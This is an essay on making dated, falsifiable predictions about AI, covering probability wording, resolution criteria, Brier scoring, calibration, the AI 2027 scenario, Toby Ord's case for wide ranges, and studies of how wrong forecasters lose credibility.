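# Dated, falsifiable predictions about AI: the case for making them and the cost of being wrong

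## What makes a prediction about AI testable, and how is it scored?

A dated forecast is a claim that a described event will happen by a stated date, ideally with a probability attached. The events that draw the most attention in artificial intelligence (AI) are large and loosely defined. One is artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches or beats people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Another is AI that can do AI research without human help. Company leaders, academics, independent forecasters and crowds on prediction websites publish dates for such events, while other experts give ranges of several decades or decline to name a year.

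Many public remarks about AI cannot be checked afterwards. "Superhuman AI could come soon" gives no date, probability or description of the event, so nothing that happens later can count against it. To make it testable, its author has to add all three, along with resolution criteria, which are rules written in advance for deciding whether the forecast came true.

### What vague words hide

Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* gives the classic example of why a prediction should state its probability as a number. Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, the CIA panel responsible for the US government's formal intelligence estimates. In March 1951 the board issued an estimate that called a Soviet-bloc invasion of Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds he had in mind. Kent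 said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which surprised the chairman because he and his staff had understood the odds to be much lower. Kent then asked his fellow board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

The word "could" in the warning about superhuman AI is only slightly more precise than "serious possibility". In a survey reported in the CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions*, analysts and policy officers most often took "could" to mean 50%, but only 60% of the analysts and 56% of the policy officers came within ten points of that figure. For "serious possibility", the share was about half in both groups.

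Kent's remedy was a table of five grades, from "almost certain" (about 93%) through "probable" (75%), "chances about even" (50%) and "probably not" (30%) down to "almost certainly not" (7%). Some colleagues, whom Kent called "poets" in contrast to his own party of "mathematicians", objected that fixed definitions gave language a bogus precision, and that many readers would take in only a general impression however carefully anyone wrote. Kent agreed about the readers, and deplored it. He also suspected that writers were vague because they wanted an expression that seemed definite but freed them from responsibility for the judgment. He made an exception for cases where the evidence supports no odds at all, in which he thought writers should say "possible", with no adjective in front of it. Some people would put AGI in that category, and for them a percentage would only add false confidence.

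### Describing the event

A numerical prediction is of little use if nobody can tell whether the event happened. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* points out that for the question "Will Waymo expand to London?", a press release, a testing permit and a first paying passenger could each count as expansion, and they may come months apart. Metaculus, a large forecasting website, asks question writers in its *Question writing and submission guidelines* to define their terms, name an authoritative source, deal with edge cases and provide a fallback in case the source disappears. The guidelines also include a test, credited to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which asks whether a clairvoyant who can see the future could give a definite answer. The question "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" does poorly on this test, because a clairvoyant could see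 everything the AI did and still not know which goals to count.

Suppose the warning referred to AI that can run an AI company's research by itself. A testable version might give a 20% probability that, by 31 December 2027, a company that trains leading AI models will employ no human researchers and still be releasing new models. The author would also define "researcher", name the company's annual report as the source, and appoint someone to judge the outcome in case no company publishes its staff numbers.

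Anyone can check that version, but it is narrower than the original worry. A company might keep its researchers for legal reasons after they had stopped contributing, and the forecast would then fail even though what its author feared had happened. Metaculus suggests covering a broad theme with several specific questions, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

What a forecast means depends on the question's criteria. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* has about 1,900 forecasters. Its criteria, which Manifold's copy of the question reproduces, require a single unified software system that can, among other things, reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges question humans and machines and try to tell them apart. That is one definition of AGI among many, and a forecaster who uses another may give a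 very different date while expecting the same events. Criteria can also fail to settle a question. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) depended on the decision of a single outside contest, built around the Turing test. It closed in March 2025 with the result "Ambiguous", so its five forecasters never learned who had been right. Even a modest bet on cultured meat, described in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, went to an arbiter because it was unclear what "regularly" and "restaurant" meant.

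### Falsifiability, and why it does not settle the matter

The philosopher Karl Popper treated vagueness of this kind as a fault in a theory, even if it looked cautious. Popper (1957), in *Science*, compared astrology with Einstein's theory of gravitation. Einstein's theory implied that the sun's gravity bends starlight, so stars close to the sun should look slightly out of place during an eclipse. Arthur Eddington's expedition photographed the 1919 eclipse and found the shift. Popper was impressed that the theory had risked failure, since photographs showing no shift would have contradicted it. Astrologers avoided this risk by wording their prophecies loosely enough to explain away any result, which Popper called "a typical soothsayer's trick". A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it.

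Popper also argued that some early Marxist predictions were testable and turned out false, and that Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. Fixing the resolution criteria in advance leaves much less room for such reinterpretation.

Probabilistic forecasts, however, are hard to falsify. If a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance, neither outcome contradicts the forecast. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) considered a coin that comes up heads every time. People will stop believing that it is fair, but they have not logically refuted the belief, since a fair coin can produce a run of any finite length. Scientists get round this by deciding to treat very improbable results as ruled out, and Popper admitted that somebody has to choose the threshold.

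We can test a stated probability of heads by tossing the coin repeatedly, but AGI will arrive once or not at all. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%, so it makes sense to score any forecast in between.

### The Brier score

Weather forecasters faced this problem early, and they had a new outcome to learn from every day. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) noted that under existing scoring systems it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather. He wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs.

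For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, with 0 being perfect and 1 the worst possible. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Brier's own version added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are double the modern ones. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions.

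The reason for squaring the gap is that it makes honesty the best policy. Let *q* be the true chance of the event and *p* the chance that the forecaster states. With probability *q* the event happens and the score is (1 − *p*)²; with probability 1 − *q* it does not, and the score is *p*². So the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *p*² − 2*pq* + *q* = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term, *q*(1 − *q*), depends only on how uncertain the event is, so the forecaster can't change it. The first term is the penalty for stating the wrong number, and it is zero only when *p* = *q*. Nobody knows the true chance of AGI by a given year, but the same algebra works if *q* is the probability the forecaster believes. Stating any other number then gives a worse expected score, as calculated from the forecaster's own belief.

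Some plausible scores lack this property, including the plain gap without the square. Someone who believes the chance is 20% would expect a score of 0.32 for answering honestly and a better score, 0.20, for answering zero, so the rule encourages anyone who thinks an event unlikely to claim it is impossible. Statisticians call a rule "strictly proper" if the honest answer is the unique best one, and *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) sets out the general theory. Such a rule guarantees an incentive for honesty only for forecasters who want a good average score, not for those who would rather be famous for one spectacular call.

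Now take two forecasters and one event with a deadline at the end of 2027. A gives it 20% and B gives it 2%.

| Outcome | A's score | B's score | Chance A gave this outcome | Chance B gave this outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It does not happen | 0.04 | 0.0004 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| It happens | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The last two columns are a better guide than the scores to how much we learn about the forecasters from each outcome. If the event doesn't happen in 2027, B's score is a hundred times smaller than A's, but a reader who started out trusting them equally should now lean towards B by only about 55 to 45, because both forecasters thought this outcome much more likely. If the event does happen, the evidence favours A by ten to one, even though A also thought it unlikely.

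Twelve such events would all have to fail to happen to favour B as strongly as one success favours A. That assumes the events are independent, but forecasts about AI seldom are, because a single burst or stall in progress can settle a dozen of them at once.

### Calibration and its limits

With enough forecasts, we can also check a forecaster's calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and so on. Brier checked this for 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters had put the chance of rain below 20%, it rained 7% of the time. When they had put it at 80% or more, it rained only half the time, so they were badly overconfident when they gave rain a high chance.

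A weather forecaster can be calibrated just by giving the long-run chance of rain every day, but that doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Gneiting and Raftery therefore add sharpness as a second aim, meaning that forecasts should be as definite as they can be while staying calibrated. In a set of ten forecasts that Brier used as an example, it rained three times. The forecasters showed real skill by scoring 0.19 on his doubled scale, which is better than the 0.42 someone would get by saying 30% every time.

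No such record exists for AGI, so there is no obvious average to beat. Gneiting and Raftery also warn against comparing scores from different sets of questions, because some things are easier to predict than others. Someone who gave AGI a 1% chance of arriving in each year from 1960 to 2020 would have a nearly perfect Brier score, but their forecasts would have given no useful hint about when to expect it.

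### Modal year and median date

Many AI forecasts answer the question "when?", and a single year can then mean two quite different things. The modal year is the one year judged most likely. The median date is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. Take an invented forecaster with the following beliefs:

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of it |
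|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 16% | 36% |
| 2029 | 12% | 48% |
| 2030 | 8% | 56% |
| Later, or never | 44%, thinly spread | |

The modal year, the one with the highest chance, is 2027, and the median falls early in 2030. This forecaster can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while giving it only a one-in-five chance. The median is later than the mode because the forecaster's beliefs are skewed toward later years, since the event cannot happen before now but could be delayed for decades.

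Confusing the modal year with the median leads to mistakes. The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, the year in the title was the lead author's modal year, and his median had already moved to 2028. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group complained that newspapers had compared its old modal year with a newer median. With beliefs like those in the table, that comparison would show a three-year delay even if nobody had changed their mind.

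A median on its own is also hard to score, because it amounts to a 50% forecast for one date, which scores 0.25 whatever happens. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving at least two points instead. In its example, surveyed experts gave a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations would be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, and each of these is a dated forecast that can be scored.

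For example, in February 2025 the crowd's median forecast on Metaculus for the arrival of general AI was April 2030, with a 25% chance by October 2026 and a 75% chance by April 2038. The question was still open in early December 2026, so the October 2026 forecast can now be scored. Its squared error is 0.0625, which is decent but very weak evidence about the other two forecasts.

### Scenarios and forecasts

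A scenario is a step-by-step story of one plausible future, and its details are not presented as certain. It can make a distant possibility concrete and show how one development might lead to another. But the whole story is very unlikely to happen exactly as described. If it has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones happened, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. Pointing out that some detail was wrong is therefore a weak criticism of a scenario.

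The same allowance can become the soothsayer's trick that Popper described if the author counts the hits as predictions and dismisses the misses as illustrations. An author can avoid this by marking some claims as forecasts before the events, each with its own date and probability.

A scenario writer who always picks the most likely next step will tend to date events too early. Suppose a scenario has three consecutive stages, each with a 50% chance of taking one year, a 30% chance of taking two and a 20% chance of taking four. The most likely length of each stage is one year, so the writer's scenario takes three years. If the stages are independent, the chance of finishing that fast is one in eight, and the median total time is six years.

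## Why do some forecasters name dates, and why do others refuse?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of *AI 2027*, has twice published a dated story of how AI will develop. In *Broad timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) looks at much the same evidence and recommends a range of dates that spans decades. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares decline to say when superhuman AI will arrive, although they expect it to kill everyone if it does. All four take seriously the possibility that AI will transform the world within a few years. They disagree mostly about what a forecaster can know and what is useful to tell people.

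A forecaster can name a date without writing a story around it, and some arguments for naming dates don't support writing stories.

### Keeping score

The usual argument for accountability is that experts are often wrong without realising it and that dated predictions would correct them. Tetlock spent about twenty years measuring how often experts are wrong.

From the mid-1980s to 2003, Philip Tetlock put questions about politics and economics to about 280 people whose work involved forecasting, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. They divided ten points among three possible outcomes for each question, such as GDP growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25% (Collins, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*). Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, count about 28,000 predictions. WNYC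 Studios' *The Guessing Game* gives more than 82,000, probably because it counts the rating of each outcome separately.

The average expert did only slightly better than someone who gave every outcome the same chance, and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Statistical models did best. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Tetlock said that when experts were 90% sure of something, it happened about 70% of the time. The experts did beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates by a wide margin, though Collins notes that people who cite the study rarely mention this.

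Tetlock (2005), in *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, explains how experts can stay confident with a record like this. Political arguments often depend on what would have happened under a different policy, which nobody can observe, so each side can judge itself right. Twenty years after Ronald Reagan launched the Star Wars missile-defence programme, admirers still said it had hastened the end of the Cold War and critics still said it had wasted billions. Similarly, anyone who predicts an AI disaster that doesn't happen can credit the precautions. A wrong dated forecast of what AI will be able to do is harder to excuse in this way.

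But the study doesn't show that naming dates makes anyone a better forecaster. All the experts answered checkable questions, so Tetlock had no comparison group that avoided dates. They also answered anonymously, so none of them risked public embarrassment. The evidence that feedback helps comes from weather forecasting. Gardner and Tetlock rank weather forecasters among the best-calibrated professionals, and credit their habit of making explicit predictions and revising them in response to quick, clear results. The forecasters whose records Brier checked in 1950 were badly overconfident about rain, so the profession seems to have learned. Someone forecasting AGI gets no daily feedback, and has to predict smaller, nearer events to get any.

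Tetlock did find one trait that went with accuracy. He called the better forecasters "foxes", because they drew on many ideas and sources and often said "however". The worse ones were "hedgehogs", who applied one big idea everywhere and were much more willing to call things certain or impossible. Foxes still gave numerical answers to the same questions as everyone else, so their accuracy doesn't support experts who won't commit themselves. According to Collins, foxes also moved their beliefs about 59% as far as probability theory required when a result surprised them, while hedgehogs moved only 19% as far. This favours a forecaster who says 20% this year and 35% next year over one who says "inevitable" or "never" in both years.

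Accountability also depends on somebody checking the predictions. The economist Robin Hanson, replying to Gardner and Tetlock, doubted that many people want to. He had tried to sell internal prediction markets to firms, which usually accepted that the forecasts would be cheap and more accurate but still turned him down. A reporter told him that a large media company in Washington had abandoned a project to collect pundits' track records, supposedly because readers weren't interested. Tetlock says that broadcasters prefer the guest who confidently predicts a coup to the one who explains why there probably won't be one. A forecaster who names a dramatic year may therefore gain attention when the prediction is published and lose nothing when the deadline passes. As a remedy, Hanson proposed that people should think it shameful to disagree in public and then refuse to define the disagreement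 and bet on it.

### Writing out the whole story

Kokotajlo (2021) published *What 2026 looks like*, a description of the next five years of AI, in August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and continued to 2026. He pointed out that most authors know how their story will end and arrange events to get there, whereas in reality each event follows from earlier ones. He said the work made it "painfully obvious how little I know about the future". His team later used a similar method for AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*. They wrote one period after another until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again, with help from about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

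Kokotajlo thinks that a full story exposes mistakes that a summary can hide. He told Collier (2026), in the interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that writers sometimes find plot holes they can't fix, and sometimes find that an outcome they had dismissed as crazy follows from a series of sensible steps. Writing can also raise questions that nobody has asked. In his 2021 story, huge numbers of people talk to chatbots, so he had to decide what the chatbots would say about their own feelings. He guessed that companies would begin with stock denials and that customers would push them towards something more interesting, and he now considers that guess partly right.

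Dates add discipline to a forecast because its steps have to fit into the time available. Kokotajlo found the AI researcher Paul Christiano's "tales of doom" helpful, but wished they included dates, durations and numbers.

Still, a wrong step can fit into a story. In Kokotajlo's story, AI assistants play video games with their users in 2026, which seemed a natural extension of AI's earlier successes at games. He told Collier that he had overlooked how expensive it is for a model to process video and how little extra revenue the feature would bring. He said he should have done "more napkin math", which writing the story hadn't prompted him to do.

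He also argues that stories help people find out where they disagree. Two people can both expect a "fast takeoff", a quick jump from roughly human-level AI to something far more capable, while one has weeks in mind and the other has years. They can discover this if each writes a story and they compare them. A sceptic reading *AI 2027* might accept everything up to January 2027, when the leading company's AI triples the speed of its algorithmic progress, and explain what would prevent that speedup. AI Futures Project's *About Us* offered payment for this sort of criticism: $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the authors' minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality rival scenario. It also invited people who disagreed about a forecast to bet.

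Stories are good for comparing ideas about how things will happen, but comparing single years is less helpful and can make a disagreement look bigger than it is. Ord describes one forecaster who warns that AI could transform the world in a few years, and another who answers that ten to twenty years is more likely. Both are right by Ord's own probabilities. He also cites forecasts that Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil made in 2023 of when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but each spread the probability so widely that the three forecasts overlapped a good deal.

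### Vague reassurance and early warning

Dated predictions can expose complacency as well as alarmism. In October 1903 the *New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take between one million and ten million years to develop. The Wright brothers flew about ten weeks later. If the newspaper had only called powered flight "a distant prospect", its prediction would have been too vague to prove wrong.

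In a more recent case, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, so the forecast's Brier score is about 0.95, close to the worst possible.

Both examples come from Yudkowsky and Soares, who use them to argue that people are bad at judging when a technology will arrive. But they could show that the newspaper and the superforecasters were wrong only because both had given numbers. Nobody can show that Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong about timing in the same way, because they give no numbers for it.

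Gardner and Tetlock would like both sides of a policy debate to state in advance what they expect to happen, and what would make them say "I was wrong". Kokotajlo made a similar demand of his critics in 2021. He expected reality to depart from his story *What 2026 looks like*, and challenged anyone who counted this against his judgment to produce an equally detailed story they had written in 2021. Readers can see that a forecast failed without having made one themselves, but they need rival forecasts to tell whether it was a bad one. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita made this point about *The Economist*, whose predictions for 2011 had missed the Arab Spring.

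Dates also matter for early warning. In a comment under his essay, Ord writes that scientists normally keep quiet until the evidence is strong, for example until a result would occur by chance no more than one time in twenty. He thinks this is the wrong norm for AI, because the stakes are very high and policymakers need whatever partial evidence there is. The uncertainty probably won't clear up until the events are upon us, when it will be too late for most of the useful responses. He also doesn't think uncertainty entitles ministers to believe whichever credible timeline suits them. He compares ministers who do this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

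Fear of embarrassment makes people wait too. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, discusses an experiment in which smoke drifted into a room where students were filling in forms. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concluded that people fear looking foolish more than wasting effort. In the forum post that introduced *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo similarly admits that he meant his 2021 story to run to AGI and beyond, but "chickened out" and stopped at 2026.

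These are good reasons to speak early and to attach probabilities, but they don't favour picking one year. Ord himself suggests telling the public that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. The case for early warning also assumes that a false alarm does less harm than a late warning, and whether it does depends partly on how people treat forecasters who turn out to be wrong.

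### Why detail is persuasive

The chance that two things both happen can never be higher than the chance of either one alone. People often judge otherwise, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, demonstrated it on 115 people at a 1982 forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would suspend relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and more than three times as high, 0.47%, for the invasion and suspension together.

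Kokotajlo accepts the arithmetic. He told Collier that a full story is "way less likely to be true" than a few specific claims, and that he sees scenarios as a complement to ordinary forecasting. The psychological objection is harder for him to answer. He describes gaming out a possibility that had seemed crazy, finding that every step makes sense, and updating his beliefs. That description would also fit the analysts who read about Poland.

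In their defence, the analysts in Istanbul each saw only one version of the question. Those who saw the short version may not have thought of Poland, and may have put the chance of a suspension too low. Discovering a new way for an event to happen is a reason to think the event somewhat more likely. But it is hard to know how much more likely, and a test Tetlock ran on some of his experts suggests that people raise their estimates too much.

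Collins describes a test in which Tetlock asked experts, around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence, whether Canada would break up. Their probabilities for the basic outcomes added up to 1, as they should. He then split the outcomes into detailed scenarios, with different election results, referendum results, economic conditions and levels of acrimony. The probabilities now added up to 1.58 on average, and the foxes' added up to 2.09. Foxes are good at seeing how things might go either way, which may have made every scenario look plausible to them. Even with the numbers scaled back to a total of 1, the foxes were no more accurate than the hedgehogs.

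This isn't a direct test of Kokotajlo's method, because he writes one path through the future and doesn't put a probability on dozens of branches. But it does suggest that, as a precaution, scenario writers could record their probability for the main event before they start, and distrust the story if that probability has gone up a lot by the time they finish. Readers could do the same.

### Knowing what without knowing when

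Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish easy calls from hard ones, using the example of the physicist Leo Szilard. He was the first to see that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, and in 1939 he wrote a letter warning the US government about atomic weapons. He could not have predicted that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the date would have been very valuable to know, but Szilard's warning was right without it, and the government had good reason to listen.

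They take the same view of dangerous AI, which they think could be ten years away or could follow from a breakthrough tomorrow. To show that even good forecasters can't time it, they cite the Metaculus community's estimate for general AI, which was 2049 in 2021, 2037 a year later and 2033 a year after that. They think there is a strong chance that nobody will know the date until it is too late, so governments have to act without one. Yudkowsky has also called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". He worries that if he turned his intuitions into probabilities, the probabilities would be worse than the intuitions.

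Economists often find it easier to predict an outcome than its timing. John Cochrane, another of the economists who replied to Gardner and Tetlock, observed that a huge public debt has to end in growth, default or inflation, but that knowing this isn't enough to predict when. Bank runs are unpredictable almost by definition, because depositors who knew that a run would happen tomorrow would withdraw their money today. Cochrane defended hedgehogs on these grounds, with Milton Friedman as his example. Friedman published no quarterly inflation forecasts, but in 1968 he said that continued inflation would not bring unemployment down and would lead to stagflation, a combination of high inflation and high unemployment.

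Friedman's prediction had no date, but it said what would follow if inflation continued. Inflation continued in the 1970s, and people could see that he was right. Yudkowsky and Soares's central claim is also conditional. They say that if anyone builds superhuman AI with methods like today's, everyone will die. This claim can be tested without a date, but if they are right, nobody will be left to record the result. Checking their judgment beforehand requires predictions about smaller, earlier events. Some of Tetlock's hedgehogs also claimed to be right about the long run, after their short-run predictions had failed, but they disagreed so much about the long run that most of them must have been wrong.

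Planners can also do without a year more easily than without a probability. Gardner and Tetlock accept that the time and place of an earthquake may never be predictable. But a city deciding how strong to make its skyscrapers needs some idea of how likely a big earthquake is during the buildings' lifetime. Tokyo builds to the highest standards because a big earthquake there in that time is close to certain. A government choosing between an AI safety programme that takes two years and one that takes ten has a similar problem. If experts won't give it a probability, officials will rely on their own guesses, perhaps without noticing.

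Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that when extinction is at stake, even a modest chance of early arrival is reason enough to act now. That should satisfy people who already agree with them about extinction, but everyone else still has to weigh AI against other problems, and their priorities depend heavily on whether the chance of arrival in the next five years is 5% or 50%.

### A range instead of a year

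Ord gives two reasons for keeping the range wide. One is that well-informed people disagree, so anyone with a narrow range has to assume most of the others are mistaken. The other is that many of these people are very unsure themselves. He uses Kokotajlo as his example because Kokotajlo is known for expecting AGI soon. As of March 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, and his median was 2030, but he thought there was a 10% chance it would arrive after 2050. Ord thinks that if Kokotajlo summed this up as "four years", almost everyone would hear "between three and five".

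Ord forecasts when "transformative AI" will arrive, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred. In an August 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, he gave the same median and said he couldn't rule out transformative AI arriving within nine months.

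The range affects what people should do. Ord used to think it was too late to write another book, because a book takes about five years to have a real impact. He now thinks there is a one-in-five chance of transformative AI in that time, so the book keeps about 80% of its value. On Kokotajlo's figures, it would keep less than half. If Ord planned for AI to arrive in 2028, he would never start the book, and if he planned for 2038, he would ignore the risk. One commenter accepted Ord's case for a wide range but argued that most people should still focus on early arrival, because fewer people are working on the problem now and preparations for a short deadline tend to remain useful if the deadline slips.

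People who prefer single dates can argue that nobody outside the field understands a range. Another commenter tried telling friends "between 2030 and 2040" and found it came across as "pathetically vague". Ord admits that he hasn't solved this problem, but he objects to a single year because most people treat it as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining".

A forecast with a wide range can still be scored. Ord's interval implies about a 10% chance of transformative AI by early 2029. He reads Kokotajlo's forecast as implying a 28% chance by the end of the current US presidential term, in January 2029. If it arrives by then, the evidence will favour Kokotajlo's forecast by nearly three to one, but if it doesn't, it will favour Ord's by only five to four.

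The two men weren't forecasting quite the same event, and people may not agree on whether Ord's has happened. A commenter predicted years of argument over whether AI "could" take over the world. Ord conceded that his definition was vague, but said that no crisp one would serve the same purpose. He wants to know the deadline for solving problems such as alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. A measurable milestone such as the replacement of 99% of remote jobs could depend on a few jobs that people reserve for humans, much like the earlier test about a company's human researchers. He could keep his definition and add probabilities for several measurable events, as Metaculus suggests for broad themes.

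## What does it cost to be wrong in public?

A forecaster who gets a date wrong may lose credibility. People who changed their plans because of the date also suffer, sometimes losing years of their careers. Others who argue for the same cause may find it harder to get people to listen, even if they never named a date. These harms can differ in size, so a forecaster may keep a large audience after a mistake that seriously harmed some of its members.

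### How people judge an adviser who was wrong

Psychologists have often studied how errors affect credibility by asking people to judge witnesses. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007) describes two experiments in which an error damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been sure of it. In *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) asked people to choose between two opposing witnesses to a car accident. People considered whether each witness's confidence had been justified, rather than confidence or accuracy alone. MacCoun and colleagues think we treat confidence as a sign of accuracy until we learn how accurate the person is.

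Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, measured the penalty for advisers who state their confidence as a number. They showed 184 people, most of them students, head-and-shoulders photographs of ten strangers and asked them to guess each person's weight. A fictional adviser suggested a ten-pound range and stated a confidence level that averaged either 95% or 30%. For the first five photographs the adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight each time. At the end they rated the adviser's credibility on a five-point scale.

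| Adviser's confidence | Rating if right | Rating if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High (about 95%) | 4.00 | 2.23 |
| Low (about 30%) | 3.67 | 2.84 |

Confidence improved participants' opinion of advisers who were right and worsened their opinion of those who were wrong, but it had less effect on how much advice they took. For the last five photographs, the adviser gave no confidence levels and participants got no feedback. People whose adviser had been wrong moved 54% of the way from their own guess to the adviser's, compared with 84% for people whose adviser had been right. The adviser's earlier confidence made no clear difference to how far they moved. Participants thought less of overconfident advisers than of unsure advisers who had been just as wrong, but took about as much of their advice.

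The penalty also depends on people finding out who was wrong. In a second experiment, with 377 participants, those who never learned how accurate their adviser was moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser but only 60% of the way towards an unsure one. Others could find out by giving up a ticket in a prize draw. Only 35% of those with a confident adviser ever did, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one. Someone who confidently predicts AGI for 2035 benefits in the same way, because the outcome is nine years away and few listeners will look up the forecaster's earlier predictions in the meantime.

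Other people's opinions of advisers may not help either. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology published an account of an experiment in which one group rated advisers for another group to use. The ratings were too favourable, and the people who relied on them became even more over-optimistic about the advisers than the raters were.

Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, investigated why confident people sometimes get away with their mistakes. They asked 444 people online to choose between a confident and a cautious partner for a game of guessing emotions from photographs of faces. Some participants read the candidates' comments about a practice round, including the confident candidate's claim to have beaten the vast majority of players. Others watched videos in which the confident candidate said nothing about the game but sprawled across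 the chairs and spoke in a firm voice. In both groups, just over two-thirds chose the confident candidate. After participants learned that both candidates had scored below average, 60% of those who had read the boast preferred the cautious candidate, but 67% of those who had watched the videos still preferred the confident one.

In a later experiment, Tenney and colleagues found that confidence counted against a man who performed poorly only when people could connect it to the task he had done badly. They showed 536 people the same videos of two men tapping at a tablet, one confidently and one hesitantly. Some participants believed the men were doing the practice round, and others believed they were rating products. Both men's practice scores again turned out to be poor. Among people who thought they had watched the practice round, the confident man lost his lead, with 47% choosing him. Among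 those who thought he had been rating products, 63% still chose him.

This is discouraging for anyone who makes dated forecasts. A forecaster who names a year is like the candidate who boasted in writing, while one who talks gravely about the coming transformation can seem just as confident without ever being proved wrong. The comparison has limits because the participants were judging strangers on a trivial task and had no reason to defend them. People who have followed an AI forecaster for years may excuse a missed date, and people who already disliked the forecaster may never forgive it.

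### Does a percentage soften the blow?

Forecasters might hope to reduce the penalty by being open about their uncertainty. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) found that this does them little harm at the outset. In 11 studies, 4,806 participants received advice about uncertain events, then rated it or chose between advisers. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) gives examples of the advice, which was often about that day's sports games. Advisers who began with "I am not sure" got lower ratings. But advisers who gave the Chicago Cubs a 57% chance of winning did at least as well as those who said the Cubs would win, and so did advisers who predicted a range of 197 to 217 points for two basketball teams.

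Ord's commenter, however, found that "between 2030 and 2040" came across as pathetically vague, which is a little surprising. Perhaps people accept a range when it is narrow enough to use. Gaertig and Simmons also gave participants only good advice, based on betting markets, so their studies don't show how people treat an uncertain forecaster after a wrong forecast.

Jenkins, Harris and Lark, in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, tested how people judge a forecaster when an event given a low probability happens. Their 291 participants read a volcanologist's forecast about how far a lava flow would travel. Some read that it was "unlikely" to reach a certain distance, some that there was a 20% likelihood, and some read both. The lava then went past that distance. All the volcanologists lost credibility, even though an event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. Those who had given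 only the number lost the least, and those who had said only "unlikely" lost the most. In two further experiments (243 and 246 participants), forecasters who gave a range such as 10% to 30% fared about as well as those who gave a single figure.

Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, repeated the test with a stock adviser and added cases in which the adviser was right. Their experiments had 258 and 601 participants. Some advisers said a share price was "unlikely" to rise substantially, while others gave it a 20% or 25% chance. Advisers who had given a number kept more credibility when the price rose, as Jenkins and colleagues would predict, but those who had said "unlikely" got more credit when it fell. For high probabilities, it made no difference whether advisers said "likely" or gave a figure of 70% or 75%.

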